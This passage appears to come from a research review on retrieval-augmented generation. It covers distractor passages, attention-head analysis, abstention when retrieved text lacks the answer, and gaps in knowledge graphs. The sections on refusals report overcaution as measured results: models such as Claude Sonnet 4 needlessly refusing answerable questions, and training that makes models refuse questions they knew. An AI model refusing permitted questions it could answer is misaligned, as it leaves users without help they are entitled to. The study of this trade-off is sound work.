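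| Question set | No passage | Top search result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 13.8 |

Random passages lowered the score by 14 points on average. Even the top search result lowered it on StrategyQA and Fermi, which contain questions that no single passage is likely to answer, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros.

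These losses depended strongly on the prompt. Yoran and colleagues began each prompt with a few worked examples, and for the results in the table, those examples included retrieved passages. When the examples had no passages, the average loss from random passages shrank to about 5 points. The researchers suggest that examples with passages encourage the model to use whatever text it gets, relevant or not.

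They also looked at questions from the Natural Questions dataset that the model got right without a passage and wrong with one. When the passage was a low-ranked search result, 77% of the wrong answers appeared in it. When the passage was random, 37% did. Copying from the passage therefore accounts for most of the errors with low-ranked results, but most of the errors with random passages must have another cause.

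Cuconasu and colleagues later reported that random passages could improve answers. They gave four small models the gold passage for each of 10,000 questions and added either related distractors or random Wikipedia passages. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, in percent correct.

| Passages added | Related, gold passage next to question | Related, gold passage farthest from question | Random, gold passage next to question | Random, gold passage farthest from question |
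|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 27.5 | 52.2 | 31.1 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 26.4 | 56.1 | 31.1 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 58.6 | 35.3 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 23.5 | 55.9 | 34.7 |

Related distractors lowered accuracy in every row. Random passages were harmless only when there were at least six of them and the gold passage was next to the question. With four random passages between the gold passage and the question, accuracy fell from 56% to 31%. Among the other models, MPT's accuracy rose from 21% to 29% with four random passages before the gold one, while Falcon's fell from 43% to 37% with eight.

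The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 35%, comes from a more realistic test in which the prompt was not guaranteed to contain the gold passage. With four retrieved passages, filling the rest of the prompt with random passages raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 19% to 25%. Text from Reddit and strings of random words also helped. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that extra text might stop the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, but left the explanation open.

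Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced these results but found a more mundane explanation in the experimental setup. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software cut off every response after 15 tokens. Many answers were counted as wrong because they were incomplete or because the model wrote "NO-RES" even when the prompt included the gold passage. These failures were more common with short prompts, so adding random passages, which lengthened the prompt, seemed to help.

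Llama 3 was the most extreme example, scoring 15% with only the gold passage and 69% with 12 random passages added. The first score was low because nearly three quarters of the responses contained a blank to fill in, such as a row of underscores, instead of an answer.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used each model's normal chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the instructions about five-token answers and "NO-RES". Llama 3 now scored 87% with the gold passage alone. Adding 14 random passages lowered five models' scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With differently worded instructions, the effect varied more, from a loss of 5 points for Llama 2 to a gain of 2 for Qwen2.5.

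Mazuryk and colleagues kept the gold passage next to the question in these tests, so the new results do not show that random text is harmless when the gold passage is elsewhere. They also did not rerun the related distractors with the better prompt, so some of the 14 points that Llama 2 lost to a single related distractor may come from the same flawed setup. The losses that Amiraz and colleagues measured are a better guide to the harm from related passages.

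### How unrelated text weakens the right answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside five open models to find out how irrelevant text can lower accuracy. In their simplest example, they put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is". This makes the models less likely to continue with "Berlin", even though the added sentence doesn't suggest another capital.

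Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for every token in the prompt and update it layer by layer. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to 1 to that token and the ones before it, and passes on a mixture of their information in those proportions. Components called MLPs process each token separately. At the end, the model uses the list at the last position of the prompt to score every possible next token, and a higher score makes a token more likely.

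In this example, a sentence that states the right capital raises the score of "Berlin" by 4.8. The irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowers it by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3. Kukreja and colleagues traced the drop in several steps.

The model's MLPs first add associated facts to the word "Germany". The sentence about computers barely changes this step, so the model still has the information it needs. The MLPs also add associations to "Computers", although the question isn't about computers.

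Some attention heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence to the last position, where the model forms its answer. To confirm this, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the information at one word with information from another while keeping the attention weights fixed. The heads' output then shifted toward the replacement word.

Other heads attend to text that fits the question, such as a city name when the answer should be a capital. They put about 1% of their attention on unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% on a correct answer in the prompt. But they cannot remove what other heads have already copied.

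The damage shows up most clearly in a small group that Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads. To find them, they gave each head h the score

s(h) = average of a(h) × max(0, support without the irrelevant text − support with it),

where a(h) is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text, and "support" is the head's direct contribution to the score of the right answer. A head ranks high if it attends to irrelevant text and contributes less to the right answer when that text is present.

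When the prompt includes the sentence about computers, these heads shift some of their attention to it. They then support words like "Computers" more and "Berlin" less. Kukreja and colleagues split each head's output by source and found that "Berlin" lost support mostly because the contribution from the question itself had weakened. The part from the irrelevant sentence had almost no direct effect on "Berlin".

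### Blocking ten heads

If intrusion heads cause part of the harm, limiting the information they take from the added context should improve the answers. Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten intrusion heads per model, roughly 1% of its heads, and excluded those that help the model find answers in the prompt. Without retraining the model, they then blocked the chosen heads from passing information from the added context to the last position.

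On average, this mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text across four tasks: two sets of math problems with irrelevant facts mixed in, HotpotQA with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and PubMedQA with extra medical abstracts. Replacing the whole list of numbers at the last position with the one from a clean prompt recovered 98%. That method is useful only as a diagnostic, because a system that had the clean prompt could answer from it directly.

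The table gives the percentage of exact answers on HotpotQA. It shows how much irrelevant passages reduce accuracy and how unevenly that loss is recovered. The models had both supporting passages in every case.

| Model | No added paragraphs | Eight added paragraphs | Eight added, with ten heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 18 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 24 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 22 | 52 |
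| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 18 | 38 |

With four added paragraphs instead of eight, the mask did not change Llama's score and lowered Qwen's by four points. The 57% average also depends on a figure of 63% for PubMedQA. In an appendix that weights all comparable conditions equally, that figure is 45%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

The evidence for the heads' role on simple prompts is weaker. In a separate check with Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant texts lowered the score of the right answer by about 1.45, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. It is unclear why a mask of this size has so little effect there and such a large effect on HotpotQA.

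A retrieval system would also face a problem that the average does not show, because its prompt usually contains both gold passages and distractors, and the mask applies to both. When Kukreja and colleagues put helpful and irrelevant sentences in the same prompt and blocked a larger set of 20 intrusion heads from both, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models.

Kukreja and colleagues ran their main experiments on open models of about 7 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. They identified the heads using unrelated text, and applying the mask requires access to a model's internals. They also used HotpotQA and PubMedQA to test distractors from the same domain, but they did not separately test near-miss passages that suggest a particular wrong answer, such as the one about *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

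### Reconciling the results on random text

Mazuryk and colleagues found that, with a good prompt, adding 14 random passages reduced performance by at most 2.6 points. Kukreja and colleagues describe how even one unrelated sentence lowers the model's score for the right answer. Both can be true because a lower score changes the output only if another answer then scores higher.

In the experiments by Mazuryk and colleagues, the gold passage was next to the question. In the Berlin example, stating the answer added 4.8 to its score, more than the irrelevant sentences took away. A right answer with that much support can lose some of it and still rank first. In the basic experiments by Kukreja and colleagues, the model had only its parametric knowledge to rely on, so the same loss mattered more. The study by Yoran and colleagues fits this account, since the model also had no gold passage and random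 passages lowered its performance by 14 points. This is the most plausible explanation, but it isn't established, because no experiment has varied only the presence of the gold passage.

Unrelated text does not always lower the score, either. One kind of unrelated sentence raised support for the right answer in Qwen2.5-7B.

Levy and colleagues also found that their larger models improved as the number of random paragraphs increased. This is probably because the prompt's length was fixed, so each random paragraph replaced related text from the articles that held the evidence. The models may have improved because the prompt contained less text that could mislead them.

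Most distractors that top-K retrieval returns are related to the question, so random text is the less important case.

### Has the harm shrunk in newer models?

The available tests do not settle this. Even the two studies from 2026 used models from 2024 or earlier, and none of these experiments tested a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The older results on model size are mixed. Amiraz and colleagues found that a hard distractor harmed larger models less than smaller ones, but Levy and colleagues found that additional documents harmed larger models more. Reasoning might help a model ignore irrelevant passages. Jin and colleagues trained models to write down which passages were relevant before answering, and this worked better than training them to answer directly.

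Writing out the steps does not by itself prevent this harm, though. When Kukreja and colleagues inserted one irrelevant sentence into math problems, accuracy fell from 66% to 38% for Mistral-7B and from 64% to 47% for Llama-3.1-8B, even though both models reasoned in writing. Neither model was trained the way today's reasoning models are, so the result is weak evidence about how reasoning models would perform.

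### Training models to resist distractors

Several teams have reduced the harm by training the generator on prompts that include irrelevant passages. Yoran and colleagues needed only 1,000 questions to do this for Llama-2-13B on Natural Questions. Each training example paired a question with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. Afterwards the model scored 33.8 with a random passage, almost the same as the 34.1 scored by a model trained and tested without passages. With the top search result it scored 45.7, while a Llama-2 model five times its size scored at most 42.4 without this training.

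Jin and colleagues extended the method to prompts with up to 40 passages. They trained models on four datasets and tested them on nine others, where the trained models were more accurate and lost less accuracy as K grew. Training on results from both BM25 and e5 worked best, including with retrievers not used in training. Models trained on one retriever's results worked best with retrievers that make similar mistakes.

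Amiraz and colleagues tested whether harder distractors make better training material. They paired each of 800 questions with five passages. One version of the training set used ordinary search results after reranking. Another used the most distracting passages they could find or generate, and included a relevant passage in half of the cases. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts without a relevant passage and on prompts with one.

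| Test set | No relevant passage: untrained | Trained on search results | Trained on hard distractors | Relevant passage present: untrained | Trained on search results | Trained on hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 19.9 | 32.0 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| PopQA | 8.7 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 61.3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 86.4 | 87.5 | 87.0 |
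| WebQuestions | 19.0 | 30.4 | 36.8 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 59.7 |

Training on hard distractors gave the best results on all four sets when the relevant passage was missing. When the passage was present, the model scored up to 3.9 points lower than it did after training on ordinary search results, but still higher than with no training. Across all prompts, training on hard distractors gave better results on three of the four sets and slightly worse results on PopQA. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B improved on all four.

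The largest gains came from questions without a relevant passage. Half of the hard training examples had no relevant passage but still required the correct answer, so they trained the model to answer from its parametric knowledge. That works when the model knows the fact. On Natural Questions, the trained model still did not correctly answer 68% of the questions without a relevant passage, and its training had included no examples of abstaining.

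## What happens when the document collection lacks the answer?

Top-K retrieval returns K passages even when none contains the answer, so the generator has to detect that the answer is missing and abstain. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions that their knowledge base could not answer, and on average their responses acknowledged this 56% of the time. Stricter instructions and special training can raise that share, but they often make models refuse questions they could have answered.

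The similarity score gives little warning that the answer is missing, because it measures how close a passage is to the question's topic and not whether the passage contains the answer. One test question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides in the video game Minecraft (the correct answer is 4). The knowledge base held a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, but the wiki did not cover copper horse armor until that July, so the search returned pages about leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. These pages match the question closely but do not contain the answer. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context did not contain the answer, while Qwen3 32B claimed that the item does not exist and so provides 0 points.

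Qwen3 answered as if something were false because the passages didn't mention it. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives a business example of the same mistake. A user asks how much a company raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but doesn't mention fundraising, and the model answers that the company raised nothing.

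### Sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a way to tell whether an error comes from the retrieved text or the generator. They define a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks for a birthplace. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it on live questions. However, a context containing a false answer also counts as sufficient.

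In one of their examples, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The retrieved text names the publisher as the British Railways Board and gives the board's dates as 1963 to 2001. Together these facts answer the question, so the context is sufficient. In another example, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text states only that Ali lives in Paris. This context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the text added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

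A context can be insufficient because the knowledge base lacks the fact, as with copper horse armor. The fact may also be in the knowledge base but rank below the cut-off. In the Minecraft test, the passage with the answer was missing from the top five for 9% of the answerable questions. Or the retriever may find only part of the evidence, such as the name of Dahl's publisher without its dates. The generator cannot easily tell these cases apart, since each time it receives related text without the answer. A larger K may help only when the knowledge base contains the fact.

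Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts at scale. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases, compared with 81% for a check of whether the text contained the correct answer. Top-k accuracy, the measure Karpukhin and colleagues used, relies on a similar check, so it can count a search as successful even when the passages do not support the answer.

### Abstention in the models of 2024

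Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often with retrieval than without it. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that any retrieved text may make a model more confident.

These drops overstate the harm, because retrieval also makes many questions answerable. Gemini's figure comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, paired with web pages chosen by hand to support the answers. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a model that declined exactly the questions with insufficient context would have declined 22.6%, close to Gemini's 18.6%. The total does not show whether Gemini declined those questions.

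The results are clearer for the 115 cases with human labels. The table shows the results in percent for the 52 cases with insufficient context. The last column instead gives the share of wrong answers when the context was sufficient.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong with sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
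| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |

Every model abstained at least half the time, but Claude's error rate was more than ten times as high with insufficient context as with sufficient context.

On standard benchmarks, the leading models still correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think knowledge stored in the models' parameters explains most of this. Guessing also helps, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. Sometimes the passages contain part of the answer and the model supplies the rest. For one question, the passages listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to supply which of them had appeared in a particular sitcom. Some contexts were probably also mislabeled as insufficient. The human-labeled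 questions were harder to answer without sufficient context because Joren and colleagues had chosen questions that depend on it.

### Should the model use what it already knows?

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the passages lack the answer but the model knows it. Joren et al. and Thakur et al. want it to answer. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) argue that a chatbot for government policy should abstain, because its developers don't know where its parametric knowledge stops being reliable.

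Telling a model to answer only from the retrieved passages can keep it from using much of what it already knows. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without any passages. When it received three true but off-topic passages and was told to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs. With ordinary retrieval, it scored about six points lower than with no passages. For example, it could name Colin Kaepernick's football team from memory but declined to answer when the search didn't find the team. The questions were about well-known people and things, which favors answering from memory, and the test without passages had to use a different instruction.

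### Removing the answer from the knowledge base

Foo and colleagues devised a way to create unanswerable questions from any set of documents. A language model splits the documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each. Filters remove pairs that resemble each other, so that ideally only one pair answers each question. The researchers then ask each question with its pair removed from the knowledge base. The search still returns related pairs, but the right response is to abstain.

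They applied this method to 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore, with GPT-4o as the generator. The basic prompt told the model to cite its sources and say when it found nothing relevant. The strict prompt told it to rely only on the context and abstain if the information was missing. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model abstained.

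| Prompt | No passages | Five most similar pairs | All remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.8 | 40.2 | 26.6 |
| Strict | not tested | 60.7 | 49.2 |

Here retrieval made the model abstain more often, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found, probably because retrieval could not make any of these questions answerable. The model also tried to answer almost everything without passages, so its abstention rate could hardly fall. It abstained less often when given the entire remaining knowledge base than when given five pairs, perhaps because the longer text contained more material that looked like an answer.

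When GPT-4o did answer, it was usually wrong. With the strict prompt and five pairs, only 33% of its answers were at least partly correct, so it gave mostly wrong answers to about 26% of all the questions. With the basic prompt and no passages, it gave mostly wrong answers to about 75% of them. Checking the answers afterwards was also unreliable, since Gemini with web search labeled 59% of the mostly wrong answers as factual.

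### Questions newer than the knowledge base

GPT-4o may have learned some of the Singapore facts in training. Thakur and colleagues tried to rule this out by using facts too recent to have been in the training data. They built a knowledge base from the Minecraft wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025, and had a language model write 300 questions from pages created after that date. Another 700 questions came from the older pages. A second model and the researchers checked that the older pages did not answer the 300 questions from the newer pages.

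A response counts as a correct abstention only if it states that the model lacks the information. A response that denies the item exists does not count, even if it then gives an answer. The average rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. Retrieval also raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 24.3% to 68.5%.

Several changes meant to improve retrieval made abstention worse. The abstention rate fell for 11 of the models when they received ten passages instead of five. It also fell for all 12 models tested with both a reranker and query rewriting, in which a model rephrases the question before the search. This fits the finding by Amiraz and colleagues that rerankers tend to leave the most distracting irrelevant passages near the top.

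Letting models search up to two more times lowered the average abstention rate to 46.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one percentage point. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B had correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. The result for release date changes if the strict scoring is relaxed to count denying that an item exists as abstaining. The prompt did not warn models that the game might contain items newer than their training data, which might have reduced these denials. Most of the models were open-weight, and cost limited which models were tested, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

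Models also struggle when a question needs several facts and some are missing. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined passages from two existing document collections with recent news and research articles from outside them. A language model used groups of two to six passages to write questions that required connecting the facts. The collection contained none of the evidence for some questions, and for others it contained part but lacked at least one essential detail.

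Systems built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave acceptable responses to only 23% to 28% of the 3,048 questions, and did worse as the number of steps grew. But some of the questions could still be answered. Between 12% and 19% of responses matched the expected answer, and Liu and colleagues attribute these matches to parametric knowledge, meaning what the models learned in training.

### Missed refusals and needless refusals

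A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on unanswerable ones, so a useful test must include answerable questions too. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 answerable questions about invented companies, products and people, so no model could know the answers from training. To make 54 unanswerable versions, they removed the documents containing the evidence and left only related ones. Six more questions had contradictory documents or passages cut off partway through. The prompt told models to state when they could not answer. These are the results in percent for the English version.

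| Model | Correctly abstained | Refused needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 83.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3 | 22.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining on unanswerable questions, but it also refused 20 of the 54 answerable ones (37%). GPT-5 abstained almost as reliably and refused only five, so a model can be cautious without refusing so many questions it could answer. The sample is small, and results varied by language. In the Japanese original, Claude refused 14.8% of the answerable questions.

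*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in a larger test. It took questions that leading models answered correctly and altered the question or the text, for example by removing a key fact or adding a contradiction. Some changes were slight enough that a model should still answer. Across more than 30 models, those that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more needless ones, with a correlation of −0.78. GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the necessary refusals but refused over 60% of the answerable questions.

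Models were much worse at noticing missing information among several documents. When a single passage lacked a critical fact, they answered anyway 11.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.9% in the version with several documents. The two versions use different questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. Muhamed and colleagues tested extra reasoning on only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and it barely helped.

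Some other tests give much higher scores. In 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models about a metric that was missing from a long document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The benchmark tested long documents rather than retrieval, and a model that refuses too readily could also score well on it. Small models can also do well. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) told models to output "No answer" when the evidence was insufficient. With several passages in the prompt, Llama 3.1 was right 83% of the time about whether a question was answerable.

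The instructions probably explain part of this spread. When Thakur and colleagues used the context-only prompt from *RefusalBench* on their Minecraft questions, models declined many they could have answered. The type of gap probably matters too. Noticing that a document lacks a metric may be easier than noticing that the text covers four kinds of horse armor but not the fifth.

### Training models to abstain

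Irrelevant passages can make a model refuse questions it could answer without them. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues first tested which questions a model could answer from parametric knowledge. Qwen-2.5-7B refused none of the questions it knew when given no passages, but refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages.

They then compared ways of training the model to refuse. R-tuning finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to respond "I don't know." A second method adds irrelevant passages to the training examples, so that the model learns to answer if it knows the answer and refuse otherwise. A third adds both relevant and irrelevant passages and always trains the model to answer. In the table, "right outcome" is the percentage of questions that the model answered correctly or properly refused.

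| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: known questions refused | Ten irrelevant passages: right outcome | One relevant and nine irrelevant: right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 29.0 | 86.3 |
| R-tuning | 67.8 | 45.7 | 83.0 |
| Irrelevant passages | 27.0 | 62.0 | 78.7 |
| Relevant and irrelevant passages | 0.0 | 43.0 | 82.0 |

Training with irrelevant passages more than doubled the share of correct outcomes when no relevant passage was available. When one was available, this training gave the worst results, because the model had learned to refuse questions it couldn't answer from memory, even if the passage answered them. The last column probably understates this loss, because it counts some of those refusals as correct.

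Other training results are also mixed. In the Minecraft test, Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain, did so correctly on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Joren and colleagues had less success with Mistral 7B. In a fifth of the training examples, all with insufficient context, they changed the answer to "I don't know". After training, the model abstained on 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and gave more wrong answers.

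### Selective generation

A system can instead leave the generator unchanged and decide separately whether to show its answer. The simplest rule would be to abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but this would discard many correct answers. On MuSiQue, 55.4% of questions had insufficient context, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 49.5% of those correctly. It answered 83.4% of the rest correctly, so the rule would cut the number of correct answers per 100 questions from about 65 to 37.

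Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, a method called selective generation. For open models, they measured confidence by sampling 20 answers and repeatedly asking the model whether they were correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers and the probability of each. A smaller model, FLAMe, judged whether the context was sufficient. A logistic regression then combined the two signals into a score of the form

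score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·c + d·s)),

where c is the model's confidence, s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, and a, b and d are numbers fitted to examples with known outcomes. The system shows the answer if the score is above a threshold and abstains if it is below. An answer with insufficient context can still get through if the model is confident enough.

The threshold controls a trade-off between coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are correct. The best setting depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. Answering then gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 80%, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. This rule works only if the score accurately estimates that chance.

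Adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at its most selective settings and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not improve Gemma's selective accuracy on MuSiQue. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so its confidence alone probably identified most of the errors.

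The sufficiency check can also fail on questions that take several steps. FLAMe can process only a limited amount of text, so Joren and colleagues split the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any single piece was sufficient. If one piece names Dahl's publisher and another gives the publisher's dates, the check can miss that the two pieces together answer the question.

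Zhou and colleagues developed a related method that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. It first checks whether the model can answer from parametric knowledge, so that irrelevant passages don't cause the model to refuse. For the Qwen model trained with irrelevant passages, the method raised the share of right outcomes from 62.0% to 72.9% and cut refusals of known questions from 27.0% to 17.6%. But estimating uncertainty required sampling 16 answers per question, and these figures come from prompts in which all ten passages were irrelevant.

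## What happens when a knowledge graph lacks the fact?

A knowledge graph can lack a fact but hold others that imply it. Suppose a graph has no triple naming Jaxon Bieber as Justin Bieber's brother, but it lists Jeremy Bieber as Justin's parent and Jaxon as Jeremy's child. A person could work out the answer from those two triples, but top-K retrieval can easily miss the second one because it doesn't mention Justin. Raising K would not help KAPING, the system that Baek and colleagues built, because it ranks only triples attached to the entity in the question.

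Other systems follow chains of triples through the graph and can reach the second triple. In tests, most still did noticeably worse when the direct triple was missing.

### Is a missing fact false or unknown?

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that is not in the knowledge base is false, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with an example graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. If someone asks whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown".

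The closed-world assumption suits a company database that lists every employee and order. Most large graphs built from the web follow the open-world assumption, because nobody expects them to be complete. The example graph omits Curie's Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so a closed-world system would wrongly treat all three as false. An open-world system, however, can never answer "no". It could not list the Nobel Peace Prize winners who were not US citizens, since the graph might lack a winner's US citizenship.

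A prompt with ten triples usually doesn't specify whether the generator should treat a missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption) or unknown (the open-world assumption). Qwen3 32B wrongly treated a fact missing from its documents as false when it concluded that copper horse armor does not exist.

Razniewski and colleagues define a graph's recall for a given query as

recall = matching facts in the graph / matching facts in the real world.

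Curie had three citizenships and the example graph contains one, so the graph's recall is 33%. A retriever's recall counts only facts in the store, so a retriever that found the one stored citizenship would score 100% even though the other two are missing.

Measuring the completeness of Wikidata as a whole, with its over 100 million items, would require a list of everything it ought to contain. Such a list makes sense for birthplaces but not for hobbies. Researchers can measure narrower gaps, for instance by comparing the number of prize winners stated in a text with the number in the graph. Some gaps arise because the software that turns text into triples misses relations. In 2023 the best such models found only 75% of the relations in TACRED, a standard test. Razniewski and colleagues decline to give an example of an incomplete entry in a real graph because readers filled in the missing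 facts whenever their earlier papers gave one.

### Why standard question sets hide the problem

The usual tests for question answering on graphs include WebQuestionsSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA. Their creators paired each question with a formal query that retrieves the answer from the graph, and they discarded questions whose query found nothing. Systems are therefore tested only on questions that can be answered directly from the graph.

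Xu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Generate-on-Graph*, tested question answering on incomplete knowledge graphs. For 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, they randomly deleted triples on the path from the question to its answer. With 40% of these triples deleted, ChatKBQA's score on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 76.5% to 39.3%. ChatKBQA translates each question into a formal query that specifies particular relations, so the query fails if one of them is missing, even when another path leads to the answer.

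Deleting facts at random to test reasoning may remove every path to the answer. If it does, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the system can reason from the facts that remain.

### How BRINK deletes a fact and keeps the evidence

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, built a benchmark called BRINK to avoid this drawback. They began by running a program, AMIE3, that searches a graph for rules such as

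hasParent(X, Z) ∧ hasChild(Z, Y) ⇒ hasSibling(X, Y).

If Z is a parent of X and Y is a child of Z, then Y is probably a sibling of X. A rule's confidence is the share of cases meeting its conditions in which the graph also contains its conclusion. The team kept rules with at least 30% confidence that also accounted for at least 10% of the graph's triples for the relation in the conclusion.

For each rule, they picked up to 30 cases where the graph contained both the conditions and the conclusion, then deleted only the conclusion. GPT-4 wrote a question about each deleted triple. In the Bieber example, hasBrother(Justin, Jaxon) is deleted, the two parent–child triples remain, and the question is "Who is the brother of Justin Bieber?"

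BRINK covers three graphs: Family, an artificial set of family trees; FB15k-237, an extract from the Freebase graph; and Wikidata5m.

| Graph | Triples | Deleted | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 17,615 | 1,830 (10.4%) | 2,165 |
| FB15k-237 | 204,087 | 5,904 (2.9%) | 5,449 |
| Wikidata5m | 20,510,107 | 32,101 (0.2%) | 34,651 |

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues call their rules "high-confidence", but 30% is a low threshold. If a graph lists Justin, Jaxon and their sister Jazmyn as Jeremy's children, the rule's conditions hold for nine ordered pairs, including each child paired with itself. Six of these pairs are siblings, and the second child is a brother in only four. A version of the rule that concluded "brother" would have a confidence of 44% and meet the threshold.

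Some of the inferences are closer to guesses. For example, the currency of *Annie Hall*'s budget is meant to be inferred from the facts that the film comes from the United States, the United States contains New York, and New York's economic output is recorded in dollars. To check that the questions were answerable, the team gave GPT-4o the right path and the rule, and it answered 90% to 94% of them correctly. This shows that a model can apply a rule it is given, but doesn't test whether the rule is sound.

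### The Hard Hits Rate

Many questions have several correct answers, so a system can get one right without inferring the deleted fact. One Family question has four correct answers, all brothers of the same person, and BRINK deletes the triple for only one of them. That one is the hard answer. The benchmark therefore uses three measures:

- Hits@Any is the share of questions for which the system gives at least one correct answer.
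- Hits@Hard is the share for which its answers include the hard one.
- The Hard Hits Rate is Hits@Hard / Hits@Any.

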